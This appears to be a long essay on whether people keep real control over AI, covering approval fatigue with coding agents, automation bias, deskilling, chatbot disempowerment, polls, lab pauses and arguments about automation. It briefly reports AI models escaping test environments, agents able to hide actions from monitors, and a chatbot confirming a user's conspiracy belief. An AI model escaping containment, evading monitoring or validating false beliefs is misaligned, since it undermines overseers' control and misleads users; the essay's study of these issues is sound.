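An owner who rejects 1% of her AI agent's proposals may have an excellent agent, or she may have stopped reading them. Researchers can tell the difference by inserting a proposal that no informed person would accept and counting how many people refuse it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Code, its programming agent, which until August 2026 asked most users by default to approve its actions one at a time. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

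The testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anyone who understood such a command would have refused it, so the refusal rate roughly measures how many testers knew what they were approving. Late in a long session, they were about as well informed as the chair firm's owner after she had largely stopped studying new products.

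The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the code wasn't theirs. Developers might read more carefully if their own database were at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it published the result while replacing the approval requests with an automated check. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% happened within the same experiment, so low stakes alone can't explain it.

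In records of ordinary use, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so little can be inferred from the 97% alone, and rejecting a plan may often just mean asking for a change. But a plan describes what the user will get, and users evidently have opinions about that. The contrast suggests that they keep a good deal of authority over the direction of the work while paying little attention to the steps.

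### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people with different amounts of experience, using millions of interactions. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions or more, the figure was over 40%. But the experienced users also stepped in more often once the agent was working. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does after one message from the user.)

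*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves each decision as "in the loop" and one who monitors and intervenes in exceptions as "on the loop". Someone "over the loop" only sets objectives and reviews overall performance, as the chair firm's owner does when she reads the accounts. In these terms, experienced programmers have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and they may have given up very little. A person who would catch only one dangerous command in twenty loses almost no protection by switching off approval requests, and she gains time to watch for important problems.

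The figures don't prove that she uses the time this way. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt, and that alone would explain some of the rise from 5% to 9%. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the start. The rates don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may only reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

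The length of the work also affects how easily people can supervise it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and a user who comes back after 45 minutes may find only the finished work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that monitoring by exception needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one.

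A software company's records show the same shift in an organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the product. The study compared each developer's output with their own output before they used AI, and accounted for the general trend using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months of use.

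Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell, but the total grew so much that people did more reviewing than before. If the volumes and shares refer to the same periods, the number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Whether this is a loss of control depends on which pull requests went without human review. A company may be supervising by exception, sending routine changes to a machine and having people review the risky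 ones, or its reviewers may be short of time and taking whatever they reach first. The published results don't distinguish between these cases.

Reviewers also scrutinized AI's work. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as written by AI drew about 9% more human comments after the goal was set, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. They were no less likely to get a human review.

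Code quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to publish a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower problems, such as code that nobody can maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and whose developers chose when to start. The records cover only changes to code, so they don't show who decided what the product should do.

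Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that user approval of an agent's actions fails for reasons that more effort can't fix. The user wants the agent to finish her work, but she is also supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. The agent produces reasoning, plans and intermediate results faster than she can read them, and to judge any single request she has to remember what it has already done and what it is trying to do next. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan.

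Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired users will end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim. They argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan. That difference is real, and the decline during Anthropic's test sessions is consistent with it. But theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so the feedback loop remains a hypothesis. The paper's summary, "Oversight degrades the overseer", covers both tiredness, which may pass overnight, and lasting loss of skill, which needs separate evidence.

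### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. To test for it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a standard category for how suspicious it looked (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other forty were wrong.

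| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but it more than doubled a radiologist's chance of resisting a wrong one. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time. The experiment is better evidence of how strongly suggestions influence radiologists than of how many errors reach patients, because a clinic would probably not keep a system that erred on 12 of 40 images, and no patient was waiting for these results.

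Radiologists can do better with AI even if they are bad at catching its mistakes. MASAI, a Swedish trial whose screening results Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI. The AI scored the images, and radiologists read the low-risk ones once and the high-risk ones twice. Screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by about 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. A radiologist still read every image, and the hospitals mainly gave up the second reading of images the AI scored as low-risk.

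The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, letting it override both intuition and deliberation. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For instance, if a chair and a cushion cost $110 together and the chair costs $100 more than the cushion, many people say the cushion costs $10, although it costs $5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answer was right.

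In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Time pressure and the combination of feedback with payment for correct answers each changed people's overall performance, but neither removed the pattern.

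On these numbers, relying on the assistant is often reasonable, although the word "surrender" makes it sound foolish. People gained 25 points when the assistant was right and lost 15 when it was wrong, so they would come out ahead on average if it was right more than about 38% of the time. The participants also had no warning that someone had tampered with it. Their confidence is more worrying for anyone supervising an agent, because a person who feels sure has little reason to check.

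People seem to know when to overrule AI in work they understand better than it does, but the benefit shrinks as the AI improves. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. When people working alone did better than the AI, the two together tended to beat either of them. When the AI alone did better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. This weakens the argument that human approval reduces mistakes. In tasks where the AI is clearly better, the case for human approval has to be that people are entitled to decide, or that somebody must be able to stop a system whose aims turn out to be wrong.

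### Losing the skill to disagree

Very experienced radiologists were best at resisting bad suggestions, and they had built up their experience mostly by reading images themselves. If doctors rely on AI for years, fewer of them may gain that experience. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

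A drop of six points is large for such experienced doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. The patients may have been healthier. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and busier doctors may find less. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, so a change of habit is another possible explanation. Doctors who expect the screen to flag something may search less hard when it doesn't, and they could probably correct that faster than they could relearn how to recognise an adenoma. A trial that took AI away from some doctors at random would help identify the cause.

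Mitchell and colleagues place such findings in an older line of research. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who use a language model to write essays. This describes brain activity while the model is doing part of the work, and isn't yet evidence that the writers have lost an ability. Their point about beginners is harder to answer, because a doctor who trains with AI from the first day may never acquire the skill, and comparing her with her past self wouldn't reveal that.

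Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sailors who use satellite navigation have mostly forgotten how to steer by the stars, but they still choose where to go. The skills that matter for control are those needed to judge the AI's work or carry on without it. For example, an endoscopist who can no longer spot an adenoma can't tell whether the AI has missed one.

### What people ask for

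The people in the studies so far were supposed to be checking something, but in private conversations with chatbots, many people want to be told what to think or do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. A Claude model sorted the conversations by severity. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

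| How often the potential appeared | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The approximate rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. A mild case might be someone asking whether to send a message now. In severe cases, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, or the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. Some people had it write series of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Claude supplied the verdicts and scripts these users asked for, and rarely pushed them towards anything.

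The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development. It was also more common when the user was in distress or treated Claude as an authority. Conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs are almost certainly not spread evenly among users. A small number of people probably account for many of them, and most users may never have one. If they were spread evenly, someone who has three conversations a day would have one a little less than once a year.

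Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next. They compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, which makes harm possible even though a good doctor doesn't exploit it. They found signs that a user had taken on a false belief and acted on it in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that a user had done something they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had written, in about 1 in 5,600. Both rates are probably underestimates, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

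In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, the researchers found that those with moderate or severe potential got better ratings than average. Ratings were below average where people had apparently acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, partly because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who had come to believe something false still gave good ratings, presumably because they hadn't found out it was false.

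A company that trained its models only to please users would therefore encourage this behaviour. The researchers tested one standard component of training, a model that scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. The scoring model neither strongly rewarded such answers nor discouraged them. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in the rated conversations. This could be because users have fewer basic mistakes to complain about as models improve, which would leave these conversations as a larger share of those rated.

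AI can also change people's minds when they haven't asked it to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than that. The AI was also about three times as effective at getting people to give real money to a charity.

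The AI seems to have outperformed the canvassers partly by being informative. People rated it above them on all seven mechanisms the researchers had proposed in advance, including emotional appeal and information about what a donation achieves. Someone who gives money after learning what it pays for hasn't obviously lost control. But an adviser that chooses which facts to mention can strongly influence people without saying anything false, and the chair firm's owner would struggle to tell this from good advice. The AI's lead might be smaller in person, because typing takes away a canvasser's voice and face, and the participants had agreed to have a conversation, which people on a doorstep often refuse.

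### From individuals to a society

Studies of individuals indicate that having the right to approve an AI's work is a poor sign that a person is really deciding, especially when the requests are frequent and routine. People keep more control when they judge a plan as a whole or know the work well enough to spot a wrong answer. They often get better results with AI even while they miss its mistakes. The evidence on approval is stronger than the evidence on lasting loss of skill, which still relies heavily on comparisons over time whose results could be explained by other changes.

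These results for individuals can't simply be scaled up to a whole country, because errors combine differently in groups. Suppose five committee members each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of them will be wrong about 6% of the time. Now suppose all five always follow the same AI adviser, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each member is wrong half as often as before, so any study of individuals would show an improvement. But the committee is now wrong 10% of the time, because all five members make the same mistakes and can no longer outvote one another's errors.

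A society can also keep control while most of its members defer. Few people test their own drinking water, and they don't need to as long as inspectors do and voters can punish a government that lets inspections lapse. To learn whether AI weakens these checks, researchers would have to study whether the inspectors, editors, judges and opposition parties whose job is to disagree now rely on the same systems as everyone else. The experiments and records above mostly cover programmers, doctors and volunteers, and much of the evidence about everyday use comes from one company's studies of its own products.

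The tests also need a right answer. Researchers can plant a dangerous command or a wrong category and count who notices, but they can't plant a wrong goal for a town in the same way, because its residents disagree about the right one. Researchers could instead compare councils that let AI draft their options with similar councils that don't. If residents' stated wishes became a steadily worse predictor of the first group's decisions over several years, that would be evidence about how much say the public has, rather than how closely individuals pay attention.

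## Whether people would notice and push back

Anthropic's testers had only moments to notice each dangerous command, but a society would hand over its decisions over many years, and people who lost a job or a say along the way might object and band together. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that writers on gradual disempowerment mostly leave these people out. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues as well as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to add up until society collapses.

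### Feedback that resists

Jedlička's main complaint is that both accounts include feedback that reinforces a change, as when companies that profit from AI lobby for looser rules and then profit more, but not feedback that slows a change down, as when layoffs lead to a strike. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest, regulation and redistribution and give reasons why each might fail. But he is right that they say little about organised opposition, and that people in their account are mostly bystanders.

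One way people could change the course of events, according to Jedlička, is through how they interpret them, because people act on what they believe is happening. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, he thinks whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. Resistance could therefore begin before AI has replaced many people, and it could also be directed at the wrong party.

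Beliefs have larger effects once people organise around them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to get rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects a counter-movement of "AI-loyalists", people who depend on AI companies for their income and defend the industry.

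Institutions can also keep a society committed to an early choice. Britain settled a dispute over railway gauges by law in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Such choices become hard to undo because everyone builds around them. Europe, China and the United States start from different laws and customs, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in each and doubts that people will lose influence everywhere at once.

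His last mechanism is reactance, the psychological term for the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened. An AI system that monitors people or tells them what to do could provoke it. But other people may become attached to the same system and defend it.

Several of these mechanisms could weaken Jedlička's case as much as support it. Lock-in makes a loss of control harder to reverse, and a bloc of loyalists would add to the pressure to delegate. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He gives good reasons to expect a rougher transition than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but people could still end up with no say.

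### Conflict before the technology

Jedlička thinks society could change before a technological breakthrough, although people usually expect it to change afterward. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. Such a response might prevent what people feared.

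He doesn't claim to know when this would happen, and he cites threshold theories such as Mark Granovetter's to explain why nobody can know. Suppose one of the chair firm's eighty employees will walk out whatever the others do, a second will if one colleague has, a third if two have, and so on. The first walkout sets off the second, and soon all eighty are outside. Now suppose the second employee wants to see two colleagues leave first. The first employee walks out and nobody follows. A survey of the staff would look almost the same in both cases, so surveys are a poor guide to whether people will act.

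Jedlička's view is hard to refute because it allows for many outcomes. Events could follow the gradual account for a long time before a sudden revolt, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He reasonably presents his view as a wider set of possible futures rather than a forecast, but this means he can't say how likely successful resistance is.

### Why resistance might fail anyway

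Kulveit and colleagues wrote before Jedlička, but their paper contains most of a reply. Their argument that careful firms lose to less careful rivals also applies to countries that limit AI. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI as useful, but mainly as stopgaps.

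They would also say that each step looks like an improvement. In a CBS News and YouGov poll reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more workers expect AI to make their own job easier than harder, even though they tend to expect it to reduce the number of jobs overall. Someone who believes both has a reason to welcome AI in her own job and to fear the effects of its widespread use.

Resistance may get harder over time if AI helps states stop protests before they begin. If so, it matters a great deal that Jedlička's conflict comes early, while governments and employers still need people who can refuse to cooperate.

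### What people say they want

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. They came from a panel that represents the whole population, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Most of them (64%) thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was "about right", and 8% said it was "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

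In the same poll, about eight in ten respondents said it should be "extremely" or "very" important to the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

These answers show that people care about human control, but not how much they would give up for it, because respondents could call more than one aim very important. "Human control" is also vague. It could mean control by a president, a board of directors or an electorate, so someone who wants AI under human control may or may not want a say themselves.

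In the CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, but most wanted to slow it down. They didn't expect AI companies to manage it responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict its development than to promote it. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US may be able to slow down and still stay ahead. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely, for example by training on the output of American models. If American companies held each new model back for six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power would use up part of the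 lead but probably not all of it. If these estimates are right, a country that holds back gives up less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. The argument doesn't apply to the chair firm, because its rival can undercut it without copying its agents.

Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that six in ten of 1,005 registered voters already said in January that the use of AI was moving too quickly. The small difference from September isn't evidence of a trend, because the January question was about use rather than development and went only to registered voters. Of those voters, 53% said AI had made little difference to their lives so far.

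People seem less sure what to do about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". People have noticed, at least in a general way, but voters who want more human control have no obvious party to vote for.

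### What resistance achieved in 2026

Some of the most visible resistance came from inside the AI companies. In July, 1,134 of their employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signers. Their number soon passed 1,200. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no company could realistically slow down alone, which is the same problem the two owners had in the chair example.

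Two companies have slowed their training of advanced AI. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and again in September, after another escape attempt. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by then, though smaller-scale research continues.

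Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. That fits Jedlička's idea that people will act on what they expect AI to become. But Jedlička has movements and political conflict in mind, whereas a company's managers made this decision. A six-week delay is also far too small to count as a social singularity.

The pauses also test the claim that competitors displace anyone who resists. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to a Chinese news report, Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). OpenAI evidently withstood this, because by late November it had released two new models, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. But a pause of a few weeks is a mild test, since Kulveit and colleagues are worried about companies that hold back for years.

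The pauses are good evidence that executives at both companies still have the authority to stop their most important work, but weaker evidence that they know when to use it. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

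The public had no part in these decisions. Amodei says voluntary steps are not enough and wants Congress to act. His proposals include risk assessments before each training run, audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists another of Amodei's proposals, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their own successors. The speed limit would come closest to reserving a decision for people, because it would keep them involved in making the next generation of AI. OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety techniques improved. In early December, all of these were still proposals.

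By early October, California had banned firing decisions made by AI alone, Illinois had an audit law for AI, and Texas had halted approvals of data centres. The main federal step was a voluntary White House accord, which nobody can enforce in court.

| 2026 | Effect on AI development | Effect on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None directly; signers asked for the means to slow it | None so far |
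| OpenAI's pauses | Slowed it for a short time | Executives showed they could stop the work |
| Anthropic's delay | Slows one model by at least six weeks | The same |
| California's ban on AI-only firing | Little | Keeps a person in one kind of decision |
| Illinois's audit law | Regulates it | Gives people information, but no decision |
| Texas's halt to data-centre approvals | Slows construction | Little; officials decide what companies build, not what people delegate |
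| White House accord | Regulates it only if companies comply | Little |

Only California's ban clearly reserves a decision for a person, and it may not do so in practice. A manager who signs all two hundred recommended dismissals has still complied with a rule that a person must take part. The other measures mostly affect how fast or how safely companies build AI. They may give people more time, but a pause in training doesn't stop anyone from handing more work to existing models. The chair firm, for example, can give its agents the whole sales department while Anthropic waits until January.

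There is also plenty of evidence that resistance is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In November it voluntarily delayed a model for the sake of safeguards, but the public can't rely on voluntary delays as it could on a promise, let alone a law. Investors haven't been put off either. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News calls the largest stock-market launch in history. Its new shareholders have an interest in how long any future pause lasts.

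By December, people in the industry were openly arguing about whether to hand the future to AI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that many of them reject the idea, but that very strong forces push towards it and nobody has a good plan for avoiding it. So people in the industry have noticed the danger. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that awareness may not be enough to prevent this outcome has so far held up better than any suggestion that people would hand over the future without a debate.

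### When a loss can be reversed

Late resistance can still work if the loss of control is reversible, which depends partly on whether anyone still has the skills to take over. Mitchell, whose work on human approval appeared earlier, told CBS News that when an AI system fails after people have stopped practising, "There's no human you can point to who can fix it." Skills can disappear too slowly for anyone to worry. If people in a profession work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, three quarters of them are still working ten years after it stops taking newcomers. After twenty years, half are left, none of them young, and most may be badly out of practice.

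People also need a legal right to get the decision overturned. The Australian government stopped averaging incomes under Robodebt because people could challenge their debts in court. An employee with no right to appeal against an automated dismissal can't force the employer to reverse it, even if everyone agrees the system made a mistake.

People also need another way to get the work done. The chair firm could replace its AI sales agent with people, but that won't help if its customers' buying systems only deal with AI agents. The railways had this problem with their track gauges, because a line that changed back on its own would no longer connect with its neighbours.

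If one of the three is missing, the other two can be useless. The chair firm's owner could still overrule her agent, but she had nobody left who could make the old product. The pauses of 2026 were much easier to reverse. OpenAI could resume training within weeks because it had kept its engineers and computers, but a firm that has gone ten years without bookkeepers can't resume bookkeeping that quickly.

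### Signs to look for

If Jedlička is right about institutions, European firms might still leave more decisions to people than American firms ten years from now. But countries with strict rules will either loosen them or fall behind other countries if competition works as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Researchers could follow firms that keep people in charge of hiring or pricing to see whether, and how fast, they lose customers.

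Laws are easier to judge by their results than by their wording. Under California's ban, it would be a good sign if managers regularly rejected recommended dismissals for reasons they could explain, and if courts overturned dismissals that nobody had really considered. An average review time of ten seconds would be a bad sign. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measurements, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. If both rose while the public said it wanted more human control, resistance would be failing, even if many laws had passed.

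Anthropic's delay offers an earlier test. If the company misses its own safety standard in January and keeps waiting while OpenAI trains its next model, that will be much better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of the delay. Pollsters could also ask more specific questions. Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but pollsters didn't ask them whether they would accept slower medical research or higher prices to get it, or which people should have that control.

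## Which decisions to reserve for people, and how

A law could reserve particular decisions for people, such as whether to fire an employee. Some writers want governments to go much further and forbid the AI systems most able to replace people. Others expect machines to take over all human work regardless of what people want, or think people should be glad to hand it over.

### Whether to reserve any

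*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the broadest case for a limit. Aguirre, a physicist, describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), their generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and their intelligence (how well they do mental work). A system with one or two of these can be very useful and still leave people in charge. He thinks a system that combined all three at the level of the best humans could replace people wholesale, and that nobody could control one that far exceeded them. Alignment wouldn't remove every danger, because a handful of companies could still absorb much of the economy.

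Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. He thinks governments could enforce the cap because so few companies make the chips, but he admits that the political will is missing. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. He argues that humanity can wait until advanced AI is safe and still get almost all the benefits, though anyone who dies during the wait would get none of them.

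In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base the limit only on how autonomous a system is. At the bottom of their scale, a model only produces text. Further up, it chooses among tools that a developer has provided and decides how long to keep working. At the top, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They examined fourteen values, such as accuracy and privacy, and concluded that greater autonomy brings some benefits but also more risk to people, and they found no clear benefit in full autonomy. To show what people contribute, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

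Programming agents now routinely write and run code, so how much this line restricts them depends on how tight the preset limits are. The line also does little to protect decisions about goals, since an agent limited to existing tools could still drop the chair firm's school orders.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do jobs, think that reserving decisions for people can't last. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. As evidence, they note that inventors often reach the same idea independently, as when lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day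 in 1876. They also argue that competition favors machines that replace workers over tools that help them, because a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while even a better vacuum cleaner needs a person in every room.

They also answer the obvious counterexamples. The United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas can replace it, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them.

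But nuclear weapons also show that people can build a technology without handing over the decision to use it. The states that have them reserve that decision for very few people, and none has used one in war since 1945. Simultaneous invention is evidence that inventions are hard to prevent, but much weaker evidence about what people must delegate to them afterwards. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A rule that an official must decide whether to stop someone's benefits regulates use, so such rules could exist even if their prediction is right about most jobs.

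They make a separate value judgement that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring material abundance, an end to much chronic pain, and cures that could lengthen billions of lives. These large benefits are the best reason to doubt that waiting would do little harm. But people could receive all of them and still lose their say in what AI is told to do, and the post doesn't explain why whoever owned the machines would share the gains. When the company launched, Mowshowitz wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that its founders' plan made sense given their beliefs. He thought those beliefs were wrong, and that the founders didn't mind outcomes he minded very much.

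Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expects AI or technologically enhanced humans to succeed people as they are now. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called this "inevitable" and gave four reasons: no government speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The last reason is the weakest, because property, law and armed force also determine who has power, and few countries or firms are run by their most intelligent member.

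Sutton also thinks people should welcome succession. He sees it as a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves to intelligent things that somebody designs, and thinks humans should be proud of starting it. Patel accepted the four steps but worried about so much power passing so quickly to entities that people don't fully understand. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over states or atom bombs anyway. That is true, but it is at least as good a reason for people to gain more influence as to give up what they have. Sutton added that he was open to change because he thought the present situation was pretty bad. Patel replied that someone who wanted change in Russia in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but said they should recognise their limits and not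 feel entitled to control it because they were here first.

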